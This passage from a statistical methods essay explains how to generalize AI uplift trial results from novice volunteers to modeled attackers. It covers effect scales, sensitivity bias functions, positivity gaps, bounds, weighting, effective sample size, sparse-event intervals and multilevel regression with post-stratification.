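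| Held constant | Value in the trial | Attackers' success with AI | Attackers' uplift (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference | 5 points | 25% | 5 |
| Odds ratio | 2.11 | 34.5% | 14.5 |
| Ratio of success rates | 2 | 40% | 20 |
| Ratio of failure rates | 0.947 | 24.2% | 4.2 |

For the odds ratio, AI raises the volunteers' odds of success from 5/95 to 10/90, a factor of 2.11. Multiplying the attackers' starting odds of 20/80, or 0.25, by this factor gives 0.528, which is a success rate of 34.5%. For the last row, AI lowers the volunteers' failure rate from 95% to 90%, and multiplying the attackers' 80% failure rate by the same factor, 90/95, gives a failure rate of 75.8%.

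All four calculations use the same trial result, but the largest uplift is almost five times the smallest. More data from the same volunteers wouldn't show which is right, because the question is what happens to people who start at 20%.

Sometimes the data show that an effect is more stable on one scale than on another. Colnet and colleagues give the example of a treatment for high blood pressure that multiplied the risk of stroke by about 0.6 both in patients who started with a risk of about 20% and in those who started at 1.5%. The risk fell by 8 percentage points in the first group and 0.6 percentage points in the second, so only the ratio was stable. Researchers could make the same comparison in an uplift trial with several skill levels, but they would need much more precise estimates than current trials provide.

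Another option is to reason from how AI helps. *Shall we count the living or the dead?* (2021) argues that when a treatment makes an outcome more likely, the ratio of failure rates (how often the outcome doesn't occur) stays stable under certain assumptions about how the treatment works. In the example, 5.3% of the volunteers who would fail without AI succeed with it. If the same is true of attackers, the gain is 4.2 percentage points, because a smaller share of them would fail without AI.

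Huitfeldt and colleagues explain that this reasoning holds only if the treatment never, or only rarely, prevents the outcome. AI doesn't clearly meet this condition. In the laboratory trial's cloning task, the models often produced incorrect sequences and recommended the wrong materials, which may have misled people who would have succeeded without AI. The share of people rescued may also differ between volunteers and attackers. Persistent attackers who fail may have come closer to success than volunteers who fail, so AI could rescue a larger share of them.

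Post-stratification and the usual weights assume that the difference between success rates with and without AI is constant within each cell. The analyst therefore doesn't need to know how often attackers succeed without AI. The other three scales require that figure, and nobody has good records of it. An analyst would have to take it from a judgment such as Righetti's estimate that 20% of biologists with laboratory doctorates could do the work without AI, then calculate the success rate with AI in each cell before averaging. Averaging the ratios by the attackers' shares generally gives the wrong answer. Although assuming a constant difference is convenient, that isn't evidence that the assumption is true. For attackers who succeed 97% of the time without AI, a constant gain of 5 points would give an impossible success rate of 102%.

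Better covariates make the choice of scale less important. If the cells separated persistent people from others so well that attackers and volunteers in the same cell both started at 5%, all four scales would give 10%.

The scales also agree if the treatment truly does nothing. Huitfeldt and colleagues give the example of a homeopathic remedy that has no effect on heart disease in a trial. A doctor could reasonably expect no effect in another population, even one with a different risk of heart disease. This reasoning does not apply to the laboratory trial's main outcome, where the two arms did about equally well. Homeopathy has no plausible way of working, whereas AI may have made no visible difference because the full set of tasks was too hard for almost every novice, an obstacle that more skilled attackers might not face.

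### Allowing for differences that nobody measured

An analyst can't remove the effect of unmeasured characteristics, but can calculate how large it would have to be to change the conclusion. Dahabreh, Robins and colleagues (2019), in *Sensitivity analysis using bias functions for studies extending inferences*, define a bias function for each arm:

u(a, x) = average of Y(a) among volunteers in cell x − average of Y(a) among attackers in cell x

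Here a is 1 with AI and 0 without it. The difference between the two functions, δ(x) = u(1, x) − u(0, x), equals the volunteers' uplift in the cell minus the attackers' uplift. If δ is zero in every cell, exchangeability holds for uplift. Otherwise the correction is

corrected uplift = reweighted uplift − sum over cells of q(x) × δ(x)

where q(x) is again the cell's share of attackers. The trial provides no information about δ, so the analyst tries a range of values. The method doesn't require naming the unmeasured characteristic, but thinking of a specific one helps in choosing the values.

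Take persistence in the running example, where 80% of attackers are novices and the reweighted uplift is 15.4 points. Suppose that 30% of the volunteers in each cell are persistent, compared with 70% of the attackers. Persistent people often succeed eventually without AI, so suppose their uplift is 15 points lower than other people's among novices and 5 points lower among technical people. In each cell,

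δ = (persistent share of volunteers − persistent share of attackers) × (uplift of persistent people − uplift of others)

For novices the correction is (0.3 − 0.7) × (−15) = 6 points, and for technical people it is (0.3 − 0.7) × (−5) = 2 points. The average correction is 0.8 × 6 + 0.2 × 2 = 5.2 points, so the corrected uplift is 10.2 points. If persistence instead raised uplift by the same amounts, because persistent people get more out of the AI, the corrected uplift would be 20.6 points. The analyst would have to report both figures unless there was evidence about whether persistence raises or lowers uplift.

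Dahabreh and colleagues tried the method on two centers of a hepatitis C trial that compared a drug with no treatment. They used 94 patients at one center as the trial and 92 at the other as the target population, and estimated the drug's effect on platelet counts, measured in thousands. To choose plausible values for δ, they looked at how much average results varied among the trial's ten centers. The largest and smallest averages differed by about 40 with the drug and 56 without it, so they let δ range from −60 to +60. The estimated effect at the second center changed direction only when δ was below about −25 or −30, depending on the estimator. They judged the result only moderately sensitive to unmeasured differences.

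This method suits outcomes without upper or lower limits. With success rates, an analyst can easily choose values that imply impossible rates. If 10% of novice volunteers succeed without AI and u(0, x) is 15 points, novice attackers would have a success rate of −5%. It is safer to start with plausible success rates for attackers in both arms and calculate δ from them.

The corrected estimate for each value of δ also has its own confidence interval, because the correction doesn't remove chance variation in the trial. Even without that variation, fairly small unmeasured differences can change a decision. Suppose a developer would add safeguards if uplift among attackers were above 10 points. The estimate of 15.4 is above that threshold, but an average δ of 5.4 points would lower it to 10. That is less than half of the 13-point gap between RAND's two skill groups, so an unmeasured characteristic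 wouldn't need to matter as much as skill appears to.

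## What can be said about attackers unlike anyone in the trial?

A bias function can allow for differences between volunteers and attackers in the same cell, but some cells may contain attackers and no volunteers. The trial by Hong and colleagues has such cells because it accepted only volunteers with at most two weeks of laboratory experience. For a biologist with five years of laboratory experience, the weight q(x)/p(x) is a positive number divided by zero, so no weights can make the trial's results represent trained biologists.

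### Excluded by rule or absent by chance

Zivich, Edwards and colleagues (2023), in *Synthesis estimators for transportability with positivity violations by a continuous covariate*, call this kind of gap a structural violation of positivity. In a random violation, people of some kind could have joined the trial, but none did. Suppose 2% of the people the organizers could recruit have a professional background in security (an invented figure). A trial of 153 people then has about a 5% chance of including nobody with this background. But estimating uplift in a cell requires people in both arms, and there is a 38% chance that at least one arm has none. Recruiting more people under the same rules would probably close this gap, but would never close a structural one.

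Some structural gaps are harder to see than a limit on experience. Hong and colleagues also turned away anyone who refused random assignment or the laboratory's safety rules. Some attackers would refuse both, and the covariates may not record this. *Overlap Violations in External Validity* (Huang, 2024) gives a similar example from a cash grant experiment in Northern Uganda. Everyone in the experiment had applied for a grant, which took some initiative, but the region also includes people who would never have applied. Weighting participants by characteristics such as age, gender, education and possessions lowered the estimated effect on vocational training from 337 hours to 207. The weights still couldn't represent people without the initiative to apply, and measuring initiative wouldn't have helped, because the experiment included nobody who lacked it.

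Intent to attack is the extreme case. If an analyst made it a covariate, every attacker would be in a cell with no trial participants. Degtiar and Rose give the general rule that the covariates used to transport a result can't include one that completely separates the two populations. The analyst has to leave intent out and either assume that it doesn't change uplift among people who are otherwise alike, or allow for it with a bias function.

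### Checking for gaps

With a small number of cells, the analyst can count the volunteers in each cell and arm and compare the counts with the attacker model. In this invented example, 100 volunteers and 100 simulated attackers differ in whether they have biology training and programming skill:

| | Volunteers | Attackers |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 0 | 25 |
| Biology training only | 50 | 25 |
| Programming skill only | 50 | 25 |
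| Neither | 0 | 25 |

The table shows that half of the attackers have no counterpart in the trial. But when there are too many covariates for such a table, analysts use other checks, some of which would miss this problem.

One check is whether the target population's range on each effect modifier lies within the trial's range, as Ling and colleagues require. For example, they say a trial of people with a body mass index above 35 can't support conclusions about people who are merely at risk of obesity. The same check would reveal the limit on laboratory experience. The table passes, however, because the trial includes people with and without biology training, and with and without programming skill.

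*Discrete Optimization for Interpretable Study Populations and Randomization Inference* (2014) credits a stricter check to King and Zeng. Each person is a point in space, with one dimension per covariate, and the check is whether any members of one group fall outside the smallest shape without dents that contains all the other group's points. In the example, the volunteers' shape is a line between the two kinds of volunteer, and attackers with both skills or neither lie off that line. The check works here, but few real datasets with many covariates pass it.

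The most common check uses the participation score, a person's estimated probability of belonging to the trial rather than the target sample. The analyst plots the scores of both groups and looks for attackers with scores close to zero. In the example, half of the volunteers and half of the attackers have biology training, and the same is true of programming skill. A logistic regression that includes the two skills but not their combination therefore gives everyone a score of 50%. The plot would show perfect overlap, although half of the attackers are unlike any volunteer.

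Adding the combination to the regression would reveal the gap, but the analyst has to know which combination to add. *An Evaluation Toolkit to Guide Model Selection and Cohort Definition* (2019), which discusses the same check for treatment groups, warns that a single score can give similar values to very different people. A gap in the scores is evidence of a real problem, but there can be one even when the scores overlap well.

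A low score also doesn't show what is unusual about a person. According to *Hierarchical Bias-Driven Stratification for Interpretable Causal Effect Estimation* (2024), researchers who exclude people by score may not know whom their result still describes. One alternative is a decision tree, which splits people by one characteristic at a time to predict whether they are trial participants or attackers. If a branch such as "more than two weeks of laboratory experience" contains only attackers, the analyst can describe in words which attackers are unlike anyone in the trial.

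### More covariates, less overlap

Adjusting for more characteristics makes exchangeability more plausible, because fewer differences between volunteers and attackers remain hidden. It also makes overlap worse, because more combinations of characteristics have no volunteers. Ten yes-or-no characteristics make 1,024 combinations, so a trial of 153 people would leave at least 871 of them empty.

D'Amour, Ding and colleagues (2017) show in *Overlap in observational studies with high-dimensional covariates* that overlap is harder to achieve with more covariates. They compare treated and untreated people, but the argument applies to any two groups. If everyone, given their covariates, has at least a 10% chance of belonging to each group, no method can use those covariates to tell the groups apart correctly more than 90% of the time. Each new covariate can make the groups easier to tell apart.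 With many covariates that aren't strongly correlated, overlap is possible only if the two groups have nearly the same averages on most of them, and volunteers and attackers are unlikely to be that similar.

This is another reason to leave out characteristics that don't modify uplift. Adjusting for eye color, for example, would create empty cells without making exchangeability more plausible.

### Narrowing the target or merging cells

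The simplest approach is to drop the attackers whom the trial can't represent and estimate the average uplift for the rest. *Addressing Positivity Violations in Extending Inference to a Target Population* (Lu and Basu, 2024) divides the target population into three groups. The unrepresented are people whom the trial's rules excluded, the underrepresented are eligible people with very low participation scores, and everyone else is well represented.

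Lu and Basu applied this to a trial that compared two drugs for opioid addiction, methadone and buprenorphine. Their target population was 166,270 patients in national treatment records. The trial had excluded pregnant women and people under 18, who made up 2% of those patients. Lu and Basu chose to count 90% as well represented, which left 8% as underrepresented. Among the 90%, methadone raised the share of patients who completed treatment by an estimated 24.9 percentage points.

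A narrowed estimate can be valid for the people it covers, but it doesn't measure the average effect across all attackers. Huang shows that using it for everyone produces an error equal to the share of people left out multiplied by the difference in effect between those kept and those left out. Suppose 30% of attackers are outside the trial's range, and uplift is 10 points for attackers within the range and 30 points for those outside it. The true average is 16 points, so the narrowed estimate is 6 points too low (0.3 × 20).

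Zivich and colleagues point out that somebody still has to make a decision about the people left out. If a developer releases a model because it gives novices little uplift, trained biologists get the model too. The developer should therefore report, along with the estimate, what share of people were left out and what share of the increase in capable attackers they may account for. The second share can be much larger than the first, as it may be for PhDs in the GovAI model.

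An analyst could also merge cells, for example by putting trained biologists and biology undergraduates into one cell for "people with a biology background" and letting the undergraduates represent both. This fills the empty cell, but the estimate then depends on the two groups having the same average uplift. That may be reasonable for a small random gap, such as a trial that happens to include people with three and five years of programming experience but nobody with four. It is much less reasonable when the organizers excluded people because they expected experience to matter.

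In *Transportability without positivity* (2023), Zivich and colleagues tested both options on a trial where they could check the answer. The trial had sent people text messages offering tests for sexually transmitted infections, either with a kit ordered online or at a clinic. They removed the women from the data, then estimated the effect for a simulated clinic where 57% of patients were women. Restricting the estimate to men and ignoring gender both overstated the benefit of the online kits for the whole clinic, because the kits had worked better for men.

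### Extending the trend

A regression model can predict uplift for attackers outside the trial's range by assuming that the pattern among volunteers continues. Suppose uplift in a trial is 10 points for people with no laboratory experience and 12 points for people with two weeks of it. A straight line through these invented figures adds one point per week, which gives an impossible uplift of 270 points after five years. The trial can't show whether uplift instead levels off at 12 points or eventually falls to zero because experienced people don't need the help, since both curves would fit its results equally well.

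The estimate can still look precise, because a standard confidence interval measures only how much the line might move if the researchers repeated the trial with other volunteers. The interval is calculated on the assumption that a straight line is correct everywhere, so it leaves out the chance that the real relationship bends just beyond the most extreme volunteer.

Zivich and colleagues demonstrated this by simulating an HIV treatment trial that admitted only people with immune cell counts of 300 or below, while the target population included people with higher counts. When the pattern among participants continued above 300, the 95% confidence intervals from extrapolation averaged 27.5 cells wide and contained the true effect 95% of the time. When the pattern changed above 300, the intervals were almost the same width, averaging 28.1 cells, but contained the true effect only 7% of the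 time. To account for not knowing the pattern above 300, the researchers let its slope vary over a wide range. The intervals then widened to about 73 cells and contained the true effect 95% of the time.

Extrapolating with curves instead of straight lines can make the uncertainty visible. When Zivich and colleagues did this with a real HIV trial, they estimated a benefit of 51 cells, with an interval from −47 to 150. About 29% of the target population was outside the trial's range. For the other 71%, the estimate was 78 cells, with an interval from 41 to 115.

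Subject knowledge can justify extrapolation if it gives a reason, independent of the trial, to expect the trial's pattern to hold beyond its participants. Small extrapolations are easier to defend than large ones, so a trial of people with up to two weeks of experience may be informative about people with three. It also helps to know how the AI assists people. If an AI agent can do a whole task by itself, the success rate with AI should be about the same for anyone able to operate it, including people whom the trial excluded.

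For the laboratory trial, such knowledge is a reason not to extrapolate, because experts may use AI differently from novices. The lack of a clear trend among the volunteers offers little reassurance, since 84% of them scored 10 or less on a 30-point scale of biology experience. Huang makes the more general point that a trial of very similar people may find little variation in the effect and so seem easy to generalize, even though it represents fewer of the people in the target population.

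### Borrowing evidence from elsewhere

Instead of extending a trend, the analyst can use outside evidence for the missing group. The overall estimate is then

overall uplift = (share inside the trial's range × uplift from the trial) + (share outside × uplift from other evidence)

Zivich and colleagues did this for the HIV trial. From earlier drug studies, they judged that the treatment's effect outside the trial's range was between −20 and 150 cells for people with low counts and between −20 and 100 for people with high counts. These ranges put the overall effect between 50 and 94 cells, before allowing for sampling error. The method depends on accurate outside evidence. In the infection testing example, the estimate came very close to the full trial's result when the information about women was accurate, but stayed too high when it was not.

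Estimating uplift among trained biologists would require outside evidence from trained biologists. The pilot in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* doesn't qualify, because none of its ten participants had worked in a biology laboratory before. Three of the five participants with AI completed the task on their first attempt, compared with one of the five without it, but these results would only add data on novices. A suitable trial would also need a similar task, AI model and control condition. Otherwise, a difference between the two trials could come from the AI rather than the participants.

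Without such a trial, the analyst could use expert judgment, such as Righetti's assumed gain of 20 points for PhDs. If PhDs made up 30% of attackers (an invented figure) and uplift among the rest were 10 points, the overall uplift would be 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 20 = 13 points. Almost half of that, 6 points, would come from Righetti's assumption rather than from a trial.

### Working out the bounds

An analyst who doesn't want to assume anything about the missing attackers can calculate the lowest and highest possible results. A group's success rate must be between 0% and 100% with AI and without it, so its average uplift must be between −100 and +100 points. If 30% of attackers are outside the trial's range and uplift among the rest is 10 points, then

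lowest possible uplift = 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × (−100) = −23 points

highest possible uplift = 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 100 = +37 points

The range is 60 points wide, twice the share of attackers outside the trial, because both of their outcomes, with and without AI, are missing. *Non-overlap Average Treatment Effect Bounds* (Susmann, McClean and Díaz, 2025) derives bounds half as wide for a related problem, in which some people always or never receive a treatment and researchers still observe one of their two outcomes.

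The range narrows if we assume that AI doesn't lower the missing attackers' success rate on average. Their average uplift is then at least zero, and the lower bound rises to +7 points. This assumption may be false, because wrong answers from AI can mislead people.

Knowing how often the missing attackers succeed without AI also narrows the bounds. If 20% of them do, as Righetti estimates for PhDs, AI can raise their success rate by at most 80 percentage points. The table shows the bounds for different shares of missing attackers, assuming an uplift of 10 points among the rest.

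| Share outside the trial's range | No assumptions | AI doesn't lower success | Also, 20% succeed without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 7.8 to 11.8 | 9.8 to 11.8 | 9.8 to 11.4 |
| 10% | −1 to 19 | 9 to 19 | 9 to 17 |
| 30% | −23 to 37 | 7 to 37 | 7 to 31 |
| 60% | −56 to 64 | 4 to 64 | 4 to 52 |

Bounds are most useful when few people are missing. In this example, bounds without assumptions rule out zero uplift only if less than about 9% of attackers are outside the trial's range. Lu and Basu could draw a firm conclusion in the addiction study, where the effect was larger and only 10% of patients were poorly represented or missing. Methadone would still raise completion by about 12 points overall even if the effect in that 10% were four times as large in the opposite direction, which is close to the worst possible case.

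The bounds also need a margin for sampling error. If the 95% confidence interval for the 10-point estimate ran from 2 to 18 points, the range for a 30% share would widen from −23 to 37 points to about −29 to 43.

Bounds computed without assumptions are often very wide, so Huang prefers to ask how different the missing people would have to be to change the conclusion. Suppose a developer would add safeguards if average uplift were above 15 points. If 30% of attackers are outside the trial's range and uplift averages 10 points among the rest, the overall average is above 15 only if uplift among the missing attackers averages more than about 27 points. Righetti's assumed gain of 20 points for PhDs would not be enough, but a gain of 30 points, from 20% to 50%, would be.

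## How much information is left after reweighting a small trial?

Even if every kind of attacker has some counterpart in a trial, a few volunteers may have to represent most of the attackers. The estimate then depends mainly on those volunteers. The effective sample size, which measures the resulting loss of precision, is the number of equally weighted participants that would give about the same precision as the weighted sample.

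### Deriving the formula

Suppose participants' outcomes are independent and all have the same variance, σ². The plain average of m people then has a variance of σ²/m. If each person's outcome Y has a weight w, the variance of the weighted average is

variance of (Σ wY / Σ w) = σ² × Σ w² / (Σ w)²

The weights are squared because multiplying an outcome by w multiplies its variance by w². Setting the two variances equal and solving for m gives

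effective sample size = (Σ w)² / Σ w²

*On the implied weights of linear regression for causal inference* (2021) credits this formula to the statistician Leslie Kish. The result is n when all n weights are equal and 1 when one person has all the weight.

A second version uses the coefficient of variation of the weights (CV), which is their standard deviation divided by their mean. The average squared weight equals the squared mean times 1 + CV², so the formula becomes

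effective sample size = n / (1 + CV²)

Survey statisticians call 1 + CV² the design effect, a term used in *weightflow* (2026), which describes software for survey weights. Pollsters give extra weight to groups that rarely answer polls. According to *Bayesian Uncertainty Quantification for Ranked Choice Voting Polls* (2026), they can then replace the actual sample size with the effective sample size in the usual standard error formula.

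### The undergraduate example

In the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, 81% of the 153 participants were undergraduates, which is 124 people. Suppose an attacker model has only 20% undergraduates (an invented figure). Each undergraduate gets a weight of 0.20/0.81, or about 0.25, and each of the other 29 participants gets 0.80/0.19, or about 4.2. The weights add up to 153 and their squares to about 524, so

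effective sample size = 153² / 524 ≈ 45

The CV is 1.56, and 153/(1 + 1.56²) also gives about 45. The standard error grows by a factor of √(153/45), or about 1.85. For the trial's cell culture task, it would rise from 7.8 to about 14.4 percentage points.

The 124 undergraduates contribute almost nothing to this figure. With a thousand more of them, the effective sample size would still be about 45, because the 29 other people would still represent 80% of the attackers. The loss depends on how far the attacker model is from the trial sample:

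| Undergraduates among attackers | Weight of an undergraduate | Weight of anyone else | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 81% | 1 | 1 | 153 |
| 50% | 0.62 | 2.6 | 94 |
| 20% | 0.25 | 4.2 | 45 |
| 0% | 0 | 5.3 | 29 |

The effective size of 45 covers both arms. If the arms had the same mix of people, each would have an effective size of about 22, but their mixes differed. The trial's education data show 124 people without a bachelor's degree, 22 with a bachelor's or master's, and 7 whose education is unknown. Of the 22 graduates, 15 were in the AI arm and 7 in the control arm. If an analyst leaves out the 7 unknowns and computes the weights within each arm, with graduates as 80% of attackers, the effective size is 23 in the AI arm and 11 in the control arm.

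*Weighted Extensions of the Kolmogorov-Smirnov, Cramer-von Mises, and Anderson-Darling Tests* (2026) uses the sum of the two groups' effective sizes in a test statistic, but cautions that the sum is not a general guide to variance. Uplift is a difference between arms, so the arm with the smaller effective size limits its precision. In this trial the sum would be 34, but the comparison is about as precise as one between two arms of 15 people each.

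Using a regression instead of weights doesn't necessarily avoid the loss of effective sample size, because a linear regression also gives some people more influence than others. In one example in *On the implied weights of linear regression for causal inference*, the effective sample size under regression was almost 98% of the actual size for the treated group but only 48% for the control group.

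### When the approximation fails

*balance* (2023), which describes another software package, notes that Kish's formula assumes no correlation between the weights and the outcome. That assumption may not hold for an uplift trial, because analysts reweight these trials when results vary with the characteristics that determine the weights.

The formula also assumes that everyone's outcomes vary equally. For a task that people pass or fail, the variance is the success rate times the failure rate, which is largest at 50% and small when nearly everyone fails. In the earlier invented trial of 400 people, the weights of 1.6 for novices and 0.4 for technical participants give an effective sample size of 294, which implies a 17% increase in the standard error. This is an overestimate. The increase calculated from the success rates in each cell is only 4%, because the novices, who carry most of the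 weight, succeed less often, so their outcomes vary less.

The effective sample size can also be far too optimistic. *Rethinking the Effective Sample Size* (Elvira, Martino and Robert, 2018) examines the same formula as a measure of how well a weighted simulation represents a target distribution. It shows that the formula's derivation involves several approximations and does not account for the quantity being estimated, so one set of weights can work well for one outcome and poorly for another. In one of its examples, the task is to estimate the probability of a rare event, and all the weights are equal, so the effective sample size is the full n. As the event becomes rarer, the error relative to that probability grows without limit, while the effective sample size stays at n. Hong and colleagues' unweighted sample has the same problem, because its effective size is 153 but only nine people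 completed the core tasks.

The formula can also mislead if an analyst copies participants instead of weighting them. Listing each of the 29 non-undergraduates 17 times would produce a dataset of 617 equally weighted rows, 80% of them non-undergraduates. The formula would give an effective sample size of 617, although the data still come from 153 people. Elvira and colleagues describe the same paradox in simulations that resample points.

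### What one success can do

In an arm of 77 people, one success by a participant with a weight of 4.2 adds 4.2/77, or about 5.5 percentage points, to the arm's weighted success rate. The AI arm's whole observed rate was 5.2%, from four people who succeeded. A success by an undergraduate adds 0.3 points.

The trial's main results break down completions by arm but not by education. The next table shows the weighted rates for each possible number of non-undergraduates among the people who completed the core tasks, assuming both arms had the same mix of education.

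| Non-undergraduates among those who completed | AI arm (4 completions) | Control arm (5 completions) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.3% | 1.6% |
| 1 | 6.4% | 6.8% |
| 2 | 11.6% | 12.1% |
| 3 | 16.7% | 17.3% |
| 4 | 21.9% | 22.5% |
| 5 | – | 27.7% |

If education made no difference to completion, we would expect about two of the nine to be non-undergraduates. The reweighted uplift would be +10.0 points if both were in the AI arm, −10.8 if both were in the control arm, and −0.4 if one were in each. Across all the possibilities, the estimate ranges from −26 to +20 points. The trial's unweighted result is −1.4 points in every case.

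The actual imbalance between the arms makes this worse. The AI arm had 18 non-undergraduates and the control arm had 11, including people whose education was unknown. With weights computed within each arm, one success by a non-undergraduate would add 4.4 points in the AI arm and 7.3 in the control arm.

### Giving up some accuracy for precision

Analysts can limit the influence of extreme weights in several ways. Normalizing the weights (dividing by their sum) has the smallest drawback. Another setting of the simulation by Dahabreh and colleagues had about 200 of 5,000 people in the trial and a true effect of about 1. There, normalizing reduced the variance of the weighted estimate from 7.0 to 1.3 and increased its bias from 0.01 to 0.07. The estimate still describes the same target population, and the bias shrinks as the trial grows. But normalizing can't improve the estimate in the undergraduate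 example, because weights computed from the cell shares within each arm already add up to the size of the arm.

Capping sets a maximum weight. If the maximum is 2, the weight of each of the 29 non-undergraduates drops from 4.2 to 2, and the effective sample size rises from 45 to 64. But the estimate now describes a population with 35% undergraduates instead of the assumed 20%, which biases it by 15% of the difference in uplift between undergraduates and non-undergraduates.

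The table compares the options for the cell culture task, using the effective sample size to approximate the standard errors. The typical error combines the standard error with the bias. The last two columns assume invented differences in uplift of 10 and 30 points between undergraduates and others.

| Weights | Undergraduates in the population described | Effective sample size | Standard error (points) | Typical error, 10-point difference | Typical error, 30-point difference |
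|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81% | 153 | 7.8 | 9.9 | 19.9 |
| Capped at 2 | 35% | 64 | 12.1 | 12.2 | 12.9 |
| Full | 20% | 45 | 14.4 | 14.4 | 14.4 |

If the two groups' uplifts differ by 10 points, the unweighted trial average is the closest estimate of the attackers' true uplift, even though it describes the wrong population. Full weighting is closer than the trial average only if the uplifts differ by more than about 20 points. This trial is too small to show whether the difference is nearer 10 points or 30, so it isn't safe to present the trial average as the attackers' uplift.

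Trimming goes further than capping and drops the people with the largest weights. In this example it would remove all 29 non-undergraduates, and the estimate would describe only the 20% of attackers who are undergraduates. With many cells, trimming tends to remove the attackers who least resemble the volunteers. Dahabreh and colleagues accept that trimming and capping may help but warn that both change which effect the analyst is estimating, which is often undesirable. The analyst should choose the cap before seeing the results, since a different cap can give a different answer.

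Merging cells gains precision by assuming that the people in them are interchangeable. Suppose 40% of attackers have bachelor's degrees, 40% have master's degrees and 20% have neither (invented shares). In the trial, the AI arm had 12 people with bachelor's degrees and 3 with master's degrees, and the control arm had 3 and 4. Merging these two groups raises the AI arm's effective size from 15 to 23 and leaves the control arm's at about 11. But people with bachelor's degrees then make up 80% of the merged group in the AI arm and 43% in the control arm, compared with 50% in the attacker model. Because each arm represents a different mix, the merged estimate doesn't describe any single population. If people with master's degrees succeed more often regardless of AI, the difference in mix raises the control arm's success rate relative to the AI arm's, and the estimated uplift is too low.

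Penalized balancing lets the analyst decide in advance how much mismatch to accept. *One-step weighting to generalize and transport treatment effect estimates* (Chattopadhyay, Cohn and Zubizarreta, 2022) finds the most even weights that bring each arm's averages within that tolerance of the target's. A wider tolerance allows more even weights, which increases precision but also bias. If the undergraduate share may miss its target by 10 points, the weighted sample is 30% undergraduates and has an effective sample size of 57. If uplift differs by 10 points between undergraduates and other participants, the bias is 1 point.

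With one yes-or-no characteristic, this has the same effect as a cap. With several, the analyst can set a tight tolerance for characteristics that probably modify uplift and a looser one for the rest, whereas a cap may distort any of them. The estimate describes a population with the averages that the weights achieved, so the analyst should report those averages next to the intended ones.

### Intervals with few successes

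Even without weights, Hong and colleagues had too few successes for the z-test they had planned, which relies on a normal approximation. They switched to Fisher's exact test before learning who was in which arm. Their 95% confidence interval for the difference in completion runs from −9.9 to 6.9 percentage points. Fisher's test requires whole-number counts, so an analyst can't simply apply it to weighted successes.

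Public health statisticians face a similar problem when they compare death rates between places with different age structures. They post-stratify, with age groups as the cells and a standard population as the target. Talih, Anderson and Parker (2022) explain in *Evaluation of four gamma-based methods for calculating confidence intervals* that an exact confidence interval exists for a simple death rate, but that statisticians know of none for a weighted rate.

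In *Evaluation of stability of directly standardized rates for sparse data*, Morris, Tan and colleagues (2018) tested the approximate methods on simulated data with 19 age groups. With five expected events in total, the usual 95% intervals based on the normal distribution contained the true rate only 87% to 90% of the time. They found these intervals unsuitable below 100 events. Two other methods worked well from about ten events, and Morris and colleagues recommend not giving a weighted rate when there are fewer than ten. The US National Center for Health Statistics, where Talih and colleagues work, used a minimum of 20 events at the time of their study. The laboratory trial had four completions in one arm and five in the other, which is below both limits.

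Suppose all four people who completed the core tasks in the AI arm were undergraduates. The weighted success rate would be 1.3%, and the usual formula would give an interval from about 0% to 2.5%. This interval is far too narrow. Non-undergraduates represent 80% of the modeled attackers, but an arm with the trial's overall mix would have only about 15 of them. If none of those 15 succeeded, the true success rate for non-undergraduates could still be as high as 22%.

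The bootstrap, which Dahabreh and colleagues generally recommend, has the same problem. It draws many new samples from the participants, with replacement, and measures how much the estimate varies across those samples. If no non-undergraduate succeeded in the trial, none will succeed in any of the new samples. If exactly one did, about 37% of the samples will leave that person out, and others will include them two or three times. The estimate then changes in steps of about 5.5 points, and the interval mostly reflects how often that one person was drawn.

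The Fay–Feuer method is more cautious. It approximates the weighted rate with a gamma distribution, and before calculating the upper limit it adds one imaginary event to the cell where an event counts most. With four undergraduate successes, it gives an interval from 0.4% to 21%. Of the four methods Talih and colleagues compared in simulations, it was the only one whose 95% intervals never fell below 95% coverage, though they were often wider than necessary. The simulations tested only single rates, so they don't show how well the method would work for a difference between two arms.

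When an outcome is as rare as completing the core tasks, a single reweighted uplift figure would suggest more certainty than the trial provides. The analyst should therefore report the number of successes in each cell and arm, a conservative interval for each arm's weighted rate, and how much one more or one fewer success would change the estimate. The report should also give the effective sample size of each arm and the largest weight, which show how few people the result depends on.

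Intervals should be more reliable for outcomes with more successes. In the laboratory trial, 95 people succeeded at cell culture and 40 reached the milestone in the cloning task. But success at one of these tasks doesn't show that someone can complete the whole sequence. The effective sample size is still about 45, because it depends only on the weights, so the 95% interval for cell culture would extend about 28 percentage points on either side of the estimate.

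## Can multilevel models make up for sparse data?

A cell with few participants gives a very noisy estimate of uplift, but a model can reduce the noise by using information from the other cells. Multilevel regression and post-stratification (MRP) fits one model to the whole trial, uses it to estimate uplift in every cell, and averages the estimates, weighting each cell by its share of the modeled attackers. The method comes from survey research, where analysts use it to estimate figures for a whole population from unrepresentative samples. In *Locally Equivalent Weights for Multilevel Regression and Poststratification*, Giordano, Cima and colleagues (2026) reanalyze a survey that reached 4,364 married women through Twitter, 46% of whom had kept their surname. Adjusting for age, education, state and decade of marriage, MRP gave a national estimate of 29%.

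*Know your population and know your model* (Kennedy and Gelman, 2019) proposes using MRP for psychology experiments, whose participants are often first-year undergraduates. An uplift trial that recruits students has the same problem, because its participants are not representative of attackers.

### From cells to an estimate

The analyst starts by defining cells, as in simple post-stratification, from characteristics that appear both in the trial's records and in the attacker model. The next step is to fit a regression. For a task that people pass or fail, the model for a participant in cell x is

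log odds of success = α + g(x) + [β + h(x)] × A

where A is 1 with AI access and 0 without it. The log odds are the logarithm of the odds, a scale that keeps predicted rates between 0% and 100%. Here α is the average starting level and g(x) is the cell's departure from it. In the same way, β is the average effect of AI and h(x) is the cell's departure from that average.

An ordinary regression would estimate each departure separately. A multilevel model assumes that they come from common distributions:

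g(x) ~ Normal(0, σ_g) and h(x) ~ Normal(0, σ_h)

The standard deviation σ_h describes how much the effect of AI varies between cells. If it is small, the estimated effect in each cell stays close to β unless the cell has a lot of data. With several characteristics, the analyst can model a cell's departure from β as a sum of separate departures, such as one for its skill level and one for its education level. The estimate for a cell with two people in it then uses data from everyone who shares their skill level or their education.

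The fitted model predicts both outcomes in every cell:

m₀(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[α + g(x)]))

m₁(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[α + g(x) + β + h(x)]))

The last step averages the differences, m₁(x) − m₀(x), by the attackers' shares, as with any outcome model.

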